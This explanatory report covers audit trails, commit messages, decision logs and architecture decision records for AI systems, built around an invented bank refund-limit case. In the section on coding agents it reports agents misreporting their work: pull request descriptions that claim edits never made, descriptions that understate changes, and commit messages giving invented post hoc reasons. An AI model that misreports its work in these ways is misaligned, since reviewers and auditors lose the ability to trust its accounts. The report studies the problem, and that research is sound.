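# What audit trails, decision logs and design records preserve about AI systems, and what they lose

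## What are these records, and what is a rationale?

Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep records of what they change in those systems and what the systems do. Most of these types of record come from older practices in software engineering, computer security and auditing. Their later readers include engineers looking for the cause of a fault, managers handling complaints, auditors, regulators and sometimes courts.

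Such readers can usually find out what changed, when it changed and who signed, but finding out why is much harder. The glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an audit trail as a chronological record of system activities, full enough to reconstruct the sequence of events behind an operation from its start to its result. Because the definition is about sequence, an organisation can fully meet it without recording any reasons.

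### Five kinds of record

A version history is a list of all saved changes to a set of files, kept by a version control system so that people can recall any earlier version. In Git, the most common such system, one saved change is called a commit. According to Git's documentation, a commit holds the identifiers of the commits it follows, the author's name and email address with a date, the same details for the committer, who may be a different person, and a message. Git fills in the names and times, while the developer types the message, often in a single line, for colleagues who work on the same files.

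Design records state how a system works and, ideally, why its makers built it that way. The best-known short form is the architecture decision record (ADR), which the software developer Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). An ADR covers one decision in a page or two. It has a title, the context (the competing pressures), the decision, its status, and all its consequences, including the bad ones. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard wrote for a future developer who finds a puzzling choice in the code and, without knowing the reason for it, can only accept or change it blindly. *Architecture Decision Record*, a page on Martin Fowler's software site, recommends keeping such records for decisions outside architecture too. A series of these records forms a decision log. The term also covers a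 list of an AI system's own decisions with their inputs and outcomes.

An approval record is created at an approval gate, a step that a change cannot pass until a named person or an automatic check accepts it. In software, the usual gate is the pull request, in which a developer submits a change for review before it joins the main version. The simplest approval record shows only who clicked to approve the change and when. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for the record to also include who owns the decision, the rationale, exactly which model or deployment it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. The approver writes the entry, normally before the change goes live, and its likely readers work in risk, compliance or audit.

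Software writes the runtime log while it operates. NIST defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. Engineers mostly read logs to find faults. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email or payment function, and its log typically lists those calls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also capture reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), along with the plans the model rejected and the influence of retrieved information.

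*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes entries written by the agent itself, by a server that issues permissions, and by a gateway through which the action has to pass. The distinction matters because the gateway's log may still contain a payment that the agent's own log omits. It also matters when a record was made. A configuration file from before a run can show what an agent could do, but establishing what it did requires a record of the run.

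The audit trail joins all of this in time order, so that someone else can check it later. Ojewale and colleagues want it to use shared identifiers to connect technical events (training runs, deployments, changes of settings) with human decisions about them. It should also be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later alterations. A common method is the hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. In their example, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. The trail would give the bank the model version, the prompt settings and the approvals, but the bank would still have to interview staff to learn why that customer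 got that advice.

### What can change in an AI system

An organisation can alter what an AI assistant does without touching a line of program code. The parts that can change are:

- the code around the model, which passes messages in and out;
- the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds;
- the training data;
- the system prompt, a standing set of instructions in ordinary language;
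- the documents that the system retrieves and hands to the model, such as a price list;
- the tools it can call, and the descriptions of those tools;
- the policies, both the organisation's written rules and the automatic checks that enforce some of them.

Different people look after these parts. A clerk who corrects a price list may not know that an AI system reads it, and an outside supplier may update the model on its own schedule. Ojewale and colleagues note that in many deployments the relevant information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They recommend that organisations treat prompts, document indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies as versioned assets, so that there is a record of who made each change and when. Without that record, the system's behaviour can change even when the version history of the code shows little or no activity.

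### A refund limit changes overnight

In an invented example, a bank runs an AI assistant that answers customers and can pay refunds. Its system prompt lets it refund up to 100 euros without asking staff. Late on 3 March 2026, the limit in the prompt becomes 500 euros. On 2 April, the assistant refunds 450 euros in charges to a customer who had no right to the money, and two departments dispute whose mistake it was. The bank's written refund policy, which the assistant can look up, still sets the limit at 100 euros.

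The version history contains this commit:

```
commit     7c41e0a  (parent 19bd3f2)
author     M. Keller, 3 March 2026, 23:41
committer  M. Keller, 3 March 2026, 23:41
message    Update refund limit

system_prompt.txt
- You may refund up to 100 euros without asking a member of staff.
+ You may refund up to 500 euros without asking a member of staff.
```

The commit shows exactly what changed and under whose name. Its message only restates the change. Nothing in the commit indicates why the limit went up, whether anyone intended 500 to be permanent, or whether Keller had the right to set it.

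The approval entry has the fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose, filled in the way a tired colleague might fill them in:

```
type        approval
time        3 March 2026, 23:52
owner       J. Brandt
applies to  commit 7c41e0a
rationale   "OK"
conditions  none
references  none
```

Brandt accepted the change eleven minutes after Keller saved it. The entry doesn't show what Brandt read in that time, or whether Brandt is responsible for the bank's money or only for the quality of its software.

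A month later the assistant's log gains one line:

```
{"time": "2026-04-02T10:14:07Z", "agent": "refund-assistant/3.8",
 "id": "rf-5520", "tool": "issue_refund",
 "args": {"customer": "C-20817", "amount_eur": 450},
 "permitted": true, "result": "paid"}
```

The line records that the payment went out and that some check allowed it. It does not include the conversation or account data that led to the refund, or the limit the check compared 450 against. It also does not identify the text of the instructions in force, because 3.8 is the version of the application, not the prompt.

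### The parts of a rationale

A rationale is the set of reasons for a decision: the need behind it, the alternatives people weighed, the constraints that applied and the evidence they relied on. Developers who ask "why is the code this way?" can mean quite different things. For *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan and Servant (2019) therefore interviewed 20 developers about commits whose reasons they had tried to find. The interviewers first asked the developers to break the idea of a rationale into parts, then showed them nine parts from earlier research to correct and extend. The developers proposed 18 more, many of them overlapping. After merging, 15 components remained, in four groups: the objective of a change, its design, its execution and its evaluation.

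Six of the 15 provide most of the explanation for a decision. The right-hand column shows what the bank might have written down in March.

| Component | Question | Possible answer for the refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should the change achieve? | The assistant settles claims of up to 500 euros by itself. |
| Need | Why does anyone want that? | A card outage has brought in more claims than staff can handle. |
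| Constraints | What limited the choice? | Payments above 500 euros need a second signature. |
| Alternatives | What else was possible? | Temporary staff, or a higher limit for outage claims only. |
| Validation | How does the change meet the goal? | In a trial on 200 old claims, the assistant decided 196 correctly. |
| Side effects | What else does it affect? | One wrong refund can now cost five times as much. |

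A reader of the three surviving records could guess the goal from the edited line but would find none of the rest of the rationale. This pattern is common. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports finding a goal for 61 of 63 commits and a constraint for none.

The full list of 15 components covers more than "reasons" in the everyday sense. It includes who made the change, when, in which files and with what edits, all of which version control captures automatically. A team could therefore fill in several components of "rationale" without recording a single reason. Some of the interviewees wanted a narrower list. Three of the 20 removed alternatives from it, one because an alternative "is not something that you actually implement". The refund case suggests they were wrong to do so, because the bank needs to know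 in April whether anyone considered a higher limit for outage claims only.

The bank could perhaps ask Keller, but memory is an unreliable record of why a decision was made. *Developers’ Need for the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, 2022), a longer version of the study, reports that 12% of the investigations developers described concerned their own code, and that some had forgotten why they wrote it. A month later, Keller may, without lying, offer a post hoc rationale, a reason composed after the decision that may never have been the reason for it.

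### Three questions that a record may fail to answer

If the bank had written down every answer in the table, the dispute would be easier but not over, because none of the 15 components covers whether the person who made the change was entitled to make it. A change is legitimate if someone with the authority to make it did so through the proper procedure and for a permitted purpose. Keller may have had excellent reasons without having that authority, and someone who did have it, such as a head of payments, may have written nothing down. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, lists the conditions for delegated authority to be valid when someone uses it: somebody granted it, nobody had revoked it, it covered the act, and it was in force at that moment. An ordinary log records that the authority was used, but not whether any of these conditions was met. Some of the answer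 may be impossible to record, since, as Zhao and colleagues point out, even a complete set of records leaves open what an approver understood.

The bank will also want to know what information the system acted on. A language model produces each output from its context, meaning all the instructions, documents, earlier conversation and tool-call results it receives. The system could have refunded the 450 euros because the customer gave a false account of the outage, because the table of charges was outdated, or because it misread a correct table. Each failure needs a different remedy, but the log line would be the same in all three cases.

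The governing constraint is the rule, policy or instruction that should have decided what the assistant could do. The prompt set a limit of 500 euros, but the written policy set it at 100. James Alan Miller, writing for the technology publisher TechTarget, lists the applicable rule among the things that a "decision trail" must show and a traditional audit trail does not. His example is a customer account that looks active in one system while another system has a compliance block on it. Zhao and colleagues say nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim specifies its policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The assistant stayed within its limit" doesn't meet the first requirement because it doesn't specify which policy it refers to, and it is true under the prompt but false under the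 written policy.

Janssen gives a general reason why records like the bank's fall short. A record can answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure could work out the correct answer from the record's content alone. Suppose the head of payments ordered a higher limit for the two weeks of the outage, and Keller forgot to lower it again. Or suppose Keller raised it unasked, to try something out, and Brandt approved it without scrutiny. Both histories would leave the same commit, approval and log line, so no procedure that reads only those three could tell them apart, and thousands more lines of the same kind would not help.

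Janssen argues that records need two additions. The first is labels that tie events to the categories that matter, so that the edit of 3 March appears as a change to spending authority and not just as a change to a text file. The second is links between events, for instance from Brandt's approval to the delegation that entitled Brandt to give it, with the delegation's dates. So far Janssen has supported this argument only with worked cases, and has published the design of an experiment with expert panels but no results. Janssen also claims only that these additions are the minimum a record needs. A record with both would still support a wrong answer if someone applied the wrong label or left out an entry.

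## What does a version history say about a change, and how often does it say why?

Git computes some parts of a commit from the files, copies others from the settings on someone's computer, and takes the message from whatever a person or program writes. Some parts are therefore much stronger evidence than others. Only the message has room to explain why the change was made, and Git does not check whether it is true.

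### The parts of a commit

| Part | Content | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A reference to the full content of every file in the project at that moment | What the files contained |
| Parent | The hash of the previous commit, or of several after a merge | Which version the change started from |
| Author | Name, email address and date for whoever wrote the change | Nothing by itself, since Git does not verify the details |
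| Committer | The same details for whoever added the change to the history | Nothing by itself, for the same reason |
| Message | Free text | That somebody, or some program, supplied these words |
| Hash | A fingerprint that Git computes from all the other parts and uses as the commit's name | That the commit is the same one that had this hash before |
| Signature (optional) | A code that the signer's private key generates | That someone with the key signed exactly this commit |

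Git stores whole snapshots rather than edits. To show that Keller replaced 100 with 500, it compares the snapshot in commit 7c41e0a with the one in its parent, 19bd3f2, and prints the lines that differ, which programmers call a diff. The diff is the bank's most reliable record of the change because it depends only on the two snapshots, not on anything Keller wrote about them.

Each Git commit contains its parent's hash, so a version history is a hash chain, which should expose later alterations. But Git's ordinary commands for rewriting history produce a new chain that is just as consistent, and a reader can detect the replacement only by comparing it with a hash or copy kept elsewhere. Teams also routinely lose detail by "squashing" a pull request's commits into one before merging. The main history then has a single snapshot and a single message for what may have been twenty steps.

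The author and the committer differ, for instance, when a contributor emails a change to a maintainer, who commits it. Git reads both names from a settings file that any user can edit. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2024) includes a sample record with "Andrew Morton" as author and "akpm" as committer, two names for the same person. The dates come from the clock on the user's computer. If the bank's review platform timed Brandt's approval, the eleven minutes between commit and approval are the difference between two clocks, one on Keller's laptop and one on a server.

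A signature lets anyone with Keller's public key check that someone with the matching private key signed this exact commit. It doesn't show whether that person was Keller or someone who had stolen the key, or whether Keller was entitled to change the limit.

Coding agents have made the author field harder to interpret. Some agents commit through their own accounts, while Claude Code adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels are optional. Claude Code users can replace the line with any text, Cursor users can turn theirs off, and Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. The paper also describes a dispute in which a maintainer rejected an 8,770-line contribution as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted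 code, and the unlabelled commits could not show who was right.

Horikawa and colleagues also tested whether agents' commits could be identified without labels. They removed the labels from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained programs to pick out the agents' work, which made up 5.9% of the test commits. When the best program attributed a commit to an agent, it was right only 33% of the time. Some of its apparent errors may have been agents' commits that never had a label, but the program is still far too unreliable for an audit. An organisation that wants to know later which changes an agent wrote has to record this when the agent commits them.

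### Code, prompts and weights

A diff's usefulness depends on how well a reader can understand the changed lines. A programmer can usually work out what new code does. Anyone can read a changed prompt, but its effect is harder to predict because it depends on how a model responds to the wording.

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tried to check whether edits to prompts had the effects described in their commit messages. Of the 101 open-source projects they found with such messages, only seven had test cases or example inputs that they could run before and after the edit. They also confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt contradict itself. In one, a developer told the model to write code in chunks of 150 lines instead of 400, but left a later sentence asking for the next 400 lines. A diff shows the changed lines and a few lines around them, so someone who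 reads only the diff can easily miss a conflict further down.

Version control works poorly for model weights. A weights file can contain billions of numbers in a binary format, and Git normally reports only that two versions of the file differ. Printing the numbers would hardly help, since a single weight means almost nothing on its own and one training run can shift nearly all of them slightly. *Git-Theta* (2023) describes an extension to Git that compares two saved copies of a model by parameter group (the blocks of numbers that make up its layers) and lists the added, removed and modified groups. This narrows down where the model changed but doesn't show what it now does differently. If the bank's supplier retrained the model and it began to grant refunds more readily, the hash would prove only that the file had changed. To learn more, the bank would need the training data and settings,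 or a test of both models on the same customer requests.

### How often developers write down the reason

Sun and colleagues made the most detailed count so far. They started with 1,649 commits that *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) had sampled from five widely used Java projects. They removed commits that touched no Java code, bundled unrelated changes or were unusually large, then drew 63 from the rest, 12 or 13 per project. For each commit, they collected what a later developer could find on GitHub: the message, the pull request, the review comments, the comments in the changed code and the issue reports. They discarded items about other changes, which left 291 items.

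Two annotators then read 2,602 sentences and marked each one that expressed part of a rationale. They looked for nine of the 15 components that Al Safwan and Servant had identified. They skipped five that Git records automatically, such as the time and the committer, and a sixth, benefits, because they could not reliably tell it from need. They marked about one sentence in ten.

| Component | Commits with it in any source (of 63) | Commits with it in the message |
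|---|---|---|
| Goal | 61 | 60 |
| Need | 34 | 10 |
| Alternatives | 9 | 0 |
| Selected alternative | 4 | 0 |
| Validation | 2 | 0 |
| Side effects | 2 | 0 |
| Maturity stage | 1 | 0 |
| Constraints | 0 | 0 |
| Dependency | 0 | 0 |

The figure for goals includes low-level descriptions of the change, such as adding a new version of a function, so "Update refund limit" would probably have qualified. The need is therefore a better test of whether a developer explained anything. Readers can learn it from the commit messages alone for 10 of the 63 changes, and from the commit messages and everything else on GitHub for just over half.

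The reasons for a change can be scattered across several sources, as they are for one commit to OkHttp, a library that programs use to exchange data over the web. In the commit message, the developers wrote that they were dropping support for ALPN, a method by which two computers agree on a protocol, but they didn't give a reason. A comment in the changed file mentions a bug in Android 4.4, and according to two issue reports, the bug could crash an app. One of the reports also includes workarounds that the developers considered. No single source contains the goal, the need and the alternatives. Sun and colleagues built a tool, Argus, to gather this kind of information.

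Finding no documented constraints in a sample of 63 is still compatible with developers documenting them for almost 5% of such commits. Sun and colleagues also left out chat and mailing lists, because these were not available for all five projects. Some of the missing reasons may be there, but that wouldn't help a newcomer without access to the old chats. A larger problem for an AI audit is that the sample contains only ordinary software and ends in 2021, so it includes no changes to prompts or weights and predates coding agents.

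### The Linux kernel

Research on the Linux kernel seems to show the opposite. Dhaouadi and colleagues labelled the commit messages for the kernel's out-of-memory killer, the part that shuts down a program when the computer has no memory left. They found a reason in 98.9% of 366 commits. On average, about 60% of the sentences in a message gave a reason.

Part of the explanation is a real difference in practice. As Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025) note in *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*, the kernel project explicitly encourages contributors to explain their decisions, and its messages usually have five to ten sentences. In one message, a contributor explains the need for a change as well as its goal. The change gives the out-of-memory killer its own limit on log messages, because other parts of the kernel could flood the log and use up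 the shared limit, which would silence the killer too.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a reason. The annotators accepted brief value judgements, so "fix" or "cleanup" alone counted. When the three annotators could not agree about a sentence, it received every label that any of them had chosen. They had also picked this component because they expected good explanations there, so 98.9% is close to a best case. *CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) reports 84.9% to 94.3% for four other kernel modules, but those figures come from a classifier trained on the first set of labels, so they reflect the same generous definition.

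Even when people agree on what counts as a reason, reasons are often implicit. In the study of automated extraction, researchers ran software that looks for grammatical signs of cause, purpose or manner on 774 sentences in which human annotators had seen both a decision and a reason. The best version found such signs in only 41% of them. It missed a proposal to remove a piece of code, "which will make the code easier to read", although a human reader would obviously see that as a reason.

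The kernel's commit messages are probably better than those of the five Java projects, but the gap between 98.9% and one in six exaggerates the difference. Sun and colleagues' figure would also have been higher if they had counted "fix" as a need.

### Changes to an AI system's instructions

Developers explain changes to prompts less often than these figures might suggest. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 931 commit messages from 243 open-source projects, all for commits up to August 2024 that changed a prompt. Only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 said something general like "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". The other 62, about 7% of all the messages, were more specific, but some described the edit without giving its purpose. The researchers used a language model to find the messages that mentioned prompts, so they may have missed a few.

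They also estimate that about 60% of the commits that changed a prompt were adding a feature to the software. The developer may explain the feature well in the commit message without mentioning that the assistant's instructions also changed. Someone looking for changes to the prompt later would have to search the history by file rather than by message.

By 2026, many developers were packaging instructions for agents as "skills", folders with a main text file that tells an agent how to do a particular task. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,126 cases of someone copying and adapting a published skill. In 9.2% of them, the developer had weakened or removed a constraint on the agent, the same kind of edit Keller made.

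For 277 of the cases, the researchers compared the commit messages with the actual changes. An AI model labelled each set of messages without seeing the edits, using a list of 46 types of adaptation, and two of the researchers checked its labels. The researchers then compared these labels with labels for the edits. On average, the messages described 63.4% of the changes, but 59.8% of the types of change that the messages seemed to describe had no match in the edits.

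The second figure does not mean that most of what developers wrote was false. With 46 categories, a vaguely worded message can easily get a different label from the edit it describes. A developer may also have undone some of the work in a later commit, so it would appear in the messages but not in the final comparison. Wu and colleagues do not say how many of the mismatches arose in these ways. The figure is still a good reason not to use messages as a substitute for the diff.

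Only 9% of the 277 sets of messages contained no reason for the change. But the most common kind of reason, found in 76%, was an objective such as adding a feature or supporting another platform. Wu and colleagues observe that these objectives describe the action taken more than any need behind it. Only 22% of the sets mentioned a requirement that the change had to meet. As in the Java projects, developers recorded what a change was meant to do far more consistently than why anyone wanted it.

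### What coding agents write

Coding agents have made commit messages much longer. Some agents have probably also made messages more likely to give a reason for the change, but there is no good evidence yet that these reasons are more accurate than the ones people give.

Horikawa and colleagues compared agents' and humans' commits from the same projects between June 2025 and August 2026. A typical commit message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human's. Human messages had also grown slightly, from a median of 7 words in 2020–21 to 9.

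A long message may not give a reason for the change, and agents differ a lot in how often they give one. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used a classifier that accepts a message only if it explains both what changed and why. Averaged across task types, it accepted 68% of Claude's messages, 63% of Cursor's, 57% of Devin's, 41% of Copilot's and 32% of Codex's. Codex submitted about two thirds of the pull requests in the data, so the message for a typical agent-written change was less likely to be accepted than most of these averages suggest. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 70.4% for 2,823 messages in agents' security-related pull requests.

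Rahman and colleagues did not run the classifier on human commits, so their figures cannot show whether agents explain their changes more often than people do. The figure of one in six from the Java projects cannot serve as the human baseline, because Sun and colleagues counted only messages that stated a need for the change, whereas the classifier counts any kind of "why". Rahman and colleagues' data also end in August 2025, and coding agents have changed considerably since then.

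There is better evidence on whether agents describe their edits correctly. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had modified the kinds of file the description mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the descriptions were seriously inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

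Gong and colleagues classified 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In another 22%, it understated what it had changed. Understatement may matter more to an auditor, because a reader has no reason to look for an edit the description doesn't mention. Some of the false claims may have come from unfinished work. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

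The 1.7% is a rough figure and may well be too low. On a hand-labelled sample, the score found only 55% of the misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were acceptable. The 1.7% is also a much cruder measure than the 59.8% in the study of skills, because Gong and colleagues looked for whole descriptions that clearly did not fit, while Wu and colleagues compared individual claims with individual edits.

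Gong and colleagues did not score human pull requests, but two other studies compared agents with people and found only small differences. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, measured how closely the text of a pull request resembles its diff, using models to convert both into lists of numbers and comparing the results. Agents scored slightly higher than humans, at 0.94 against 0.93 with one model and 0.83 against 0.78 with another. The comparison included only pull requests that had passed review, so it left out any that reviewers had rejected for a misleading description. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents scored slightly higher than humans on commit messages (0.72 against 0.68) but slightly lower on summaries of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88).

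All three studies compare the text with the code. A description can match the code exactly and still give a false reason for the change, because the reason is usually not in the code. An agent has to guess the reason unless someone supplies it. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) found that language models stated the reason better when they received the linked issue report along with the diff. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, describes the typical agent-written message as a summary of the diff that adds nothing about the decision.

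Suppose that Keller had asked a coding agent to raise the refund limit to 500 euros and had given no reason. The agent might have written this message:

```
Raise refund limit from 100 to 500 euros

Lets the assistant settle more claims without staff, which
shortens waiting times for customers.
```

The message describes the change, gives a reason for it, and fits the diff. It would probably pass the classifier and all the consistency checks above. But Keller never mentioned waiting times. The agent inferred a likely purpose from the edit, so the reason is a post hoc rationale, and in April nobody could distinguish it from a reason that someone at the bank had actually had. Keller's own message, "Update refund limit", is less helpful, but the reason is obviously missing.

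## Do design records keep the reasons for a design?

Design records have a section for the reasons behind a decision, which commits and log lines lack. When a team fills in that section while it is deciding, later readers can learn what the team wanted, which options it rejected and why. But few public software projects write design records regularly, and the documents that AI developers publish with their models mostly describe the finished product. Developers' informal working notes contain some of the best evidence of why they trained a model as they did.

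### From argument maps to one-page records

The design theorist Horst Rittel helped develop one of the earliest methods, the issue-based information system (IBIS), around 1970. A group maps its debate by writing down each question it has to settle, the possible answers, and the arguments for and against each, so the record includes the answers it rejected. At the bank, the question might be how to clear the backlog of refund claims, and two of the answers might be a higher limit and temporary staff. Avgeriou (2017) lists IBIS among the milestones in the field, along with two successors: gIBIS, which put the maps on a computer screen, and QOC (questions, options and criteria).

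*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) advises software designers to write the documents that a rational process would have produced, even though Parnas and Clements thought no project had ever moved rationally from requirements to a finished program. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn important facts halfway through, and some choose a design because they want to try out a favourite idea. If a later change made a document wrong, Parnas and Clements advised rewriting it as though the change had been the plan all along. They openly called this "faking", and compared it to the way mathematicians publish a polished proof instead of showing how they found it.

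They also recorded every alternative they had considered and rejected, with the reasons, so that a programmer could look them up years later. A perfectly rational process would not need this record.

This is good advice for people who maintain software, because they need to understand the program as it is now, but it is less suitable for an audit. If the bank had tidied its specification in this way, the document would give the refund limit as 500 euros. It might list 100 euros as a rejected alternative, but it would not show that 100 euros had been the limit until 3 March.

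*Software Architecture as a Set of Architectural Design Decisions* (Jansen and Bosch, 2005) introduced the usual term for losing the reasons behind a design, "knowledge vaporization". Developers build a decision into a system without recording it separately, and the knowledge behind it is lost. Later developers may then break a design rule they don't know about, or preserve a decision that no longer makes sense.

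Nygard proposed the architecture decision record (ADR) in 2011 to make recording decisions easy enough for busy teams. Nygard had noticed that nobody reads or updates large documents, and wanted the records kept in the same repository as the code. Nygard did not invent the decision log, as *Architecture Decision Record* points out, and the original article for Cognitect offers only a little evidence that the format works. Over about three months, six to ten developers had joined projects with ADRs, and all said they appreciated the context.

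### An ADR for the refund limit

Suppose that the head of payments had ordered a higher limit for two weeks, and that Keller had recorded the decision in Nygard's format:

```
ADR 14: Refund limit of the customer assistant

Status
Accepted, 3 March 2026. Supersedes ADR 9 (limit of 100 euros).

Context

Since the card outage, customers have sent in more refund claims than staff can check. Payments above 500 euros need a second signature. In a trial on 200 old claims, the assistant decided 196 correctly.

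Decision
We will let the assistant refund up to 500 euros without asking
staff, until 17 March 2026.

Consequences
Customers will wait less. A wrong refund can cost five times as
much as before. The written refund policy still sets the limit at
100 euros, so the payments department needs to amend it. Someone
has to lower the limit again on 17 March.
```

This would answer most of the bank's questions in April. The commit shows only that the limit rose to 500 euros. The ADR shows that the limit should have gone back down 16 days before the disputed refund, and that someone had noticed the conflict with the written policy. It does not show who accepted the decision, because Nygard's format has no field for that.

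The format has no section for alternatives either. A careful writer can mention them under "Context", but nothing in the template prompts anyone to do so. A later template, Markdown Architectural Decision Records (MADR), asks for the options and their advantages and disadvantages. Keller's might have been:

```
Considered options
1. Raise the limit for all claims. Chosen.
2. Raise it for outage claims only. Rejected because the assistant
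   cannot reliably tell which claims come from the outage.
3. Hire temporary staff. Rejected because training takes a month.
```

*DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (Dhar, Kakran and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an architecture decision record (ADR) from TTA Hub, a system for the US Office of Head Start. In 2021, TTA Hub's developers wanted to let other organisations' software fetch its data. They considered opening up the interface that their own web pages used or building a second one for outsiders. The existing interface was ready and well documented, but the developers changed it whenever their web pages needed something new, and outside users would have made that harder. They chose to build a second interface and noted the drawback that they would have to maintain both. A new developer who wonders why there are two interfaces can find the reason in the record and judge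 whether it still applies.

### How many projects keep ADRs, and for how long

In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched public GitHub repositories for architecture decision records (ADRs) and found that adoption was low but growing every year. About half of the repositories with ADRs had only one to five. Where a project used them more systematically, two or more people usually wrote them over a longer period.

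*Context Matters* (Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar, 2026) cleaned the same data by removing empty files, unused templates and documents that were not about architecture. That left just over 4,500 ADRs in 750 repositories, an average of six each. Fewer than 2% of the repositories had more than 25.

Gupta and colleagues take the short series as a sign that many projects gave up on ADRs. They are probably right about many of these projects, but some small ones may have made only five decisions that deserved an ADR. Both studies cover only public projects, so they cannot show how often banks or AI companies keep ADRs internally.

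There is little evidence on whether ADRs help the projects that keep them. Garcia de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, examined 921 repositories and found mostly small correlations between features of the ADRs, such as their length, and measures of project quality, such as how fast developers resolved issues. This is not a very good test, because ADRs are mainly meant to help people understand decisions. In a more relevant 2024 case study, Ahmeti and colleagues introduced ADRs to an industrial software team and found that its members became more satisfied with their documentation practice and relied less on individual colleagues' memories.

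### Short templates and detailed ones

*One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) compared five templates for recording decisions. Two of the researchers first scored all five. MADR (0.90 out of 1) and Nygard's template (0.87) scored higher than a one-sentence format (0.78), an older and more detailed template by Tyree and Akerman (0.76), and arc42, a template for documenting a whole architecture (0.37).

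The researchers then tested the top two templates on 33 software engineering students. Each student wrote two ADRs a week apart, one with each template, and about half of them started with Nygard's. One decision was about connecting to an outside service and the other was about choosing a database, and both were familiar from class. Half of a template's score depended on how quickly the students finished, how often they looked at the help pages and how objective they found the template. Another 35% depended on whether they would recommend it, and the last 15% on whether they could find the sections for the context, the decision and the consequences.

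Nygard's template scored higher than MADR, with a median of about 0.8 against 0.7, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). But the scores mainly reflect convenience for the writer. Nobody tested whether a reader who had not been in the class could work out from a finished ADR why the decision was made, which is what an auditor would care about.

The students' comments suggest that MADR might have done better in such a test. Several thought it explained the reasons more clearly and less ambiguously, although it took more work. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) likewise describes Nygard's format as less expressive for decisions of medium or high complexity. A team that expects audits could reasonably keep Nygard's short format and add the list of options, which takes only a few more lines.

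### What ADRs miss

People don't write architecture decision records for decisions they didn't notice making. Suppose a bank's prompt lets its assistant refund "up to 500 euros" without specifying whether the limit applies to each claim or to each customer. If the assistant pays one customer 450 euros three times in a day, the bank will find no record of why it allowed this, because nobody considered the question. Parnas and Clements warned that programmers can make such decisions accidentally. They also observed that people who write documentation near the end of a project describe small details and take the major decisions for granted.

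Teams also leave out decisions that seem too small. Nygard intended ADRs for "architecturally significant" decisions, such as those that affect a system's structure, dependencies or interfaces. A single number in a prompt would hardly qualify, so a bank that followed this advice might never have written ADR 14. *Lore* argues that choices in ordinary code, such as how a function should handle errors, far outnumber architectural decisions, and that developers lose the reasons for these smaller choices most often.

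Even a good ADR can become outdated, because it is a separate file and developers can change the system without updating it. If Keller raised the limit to 800 euros in May and forgot to update ADR 14, its status would still be "accepted". Updating the records creates a smaller problem. If ADR 20 replaces ADR 14 in June, someone who investigates the April refund in July will find ADR 14 marked as superseded, and will have to check the file's version history to learn that it was still in force on 2 April.

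The hardest problem to detect is a recorded reason that was never the real one. Garcia de Santana Junior and colleagues report that about 63% of 5,800 architecture decision records (ADRs) already had the status "accepted", or something equivalent, when developers first added them. This suggests that most of these ADRs began as accounts of finished decisions, though the reasons in them may still be true, since the team may have debated the decision properly beforehand. When developers write up a finished decision, they can easily replace the real reason with a better one. A developer who chose a database out of curiosity will probably write about its performance. Dhar and colleagues trained language models to write a complete ADR from its title, which would produce a plausible reason even if nobody had one.

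Sometimes the reason given in a design record comes from a template. The first architecture decision record (ADR) in Green Software Foundation's *Record Architecture Decisions* gives this context: "We need to record the architectural decisions made on this project." arc42's *Architecture Decisions* has the same sentence in an example that it credits to adr-tools, a set of programs for managing ADRs. The foundation's developers may well have agreed with the stock sentence, but they also added a section of their own, and their hope there that ADRs would encourage greener software is much better evidence of what they were thinking.

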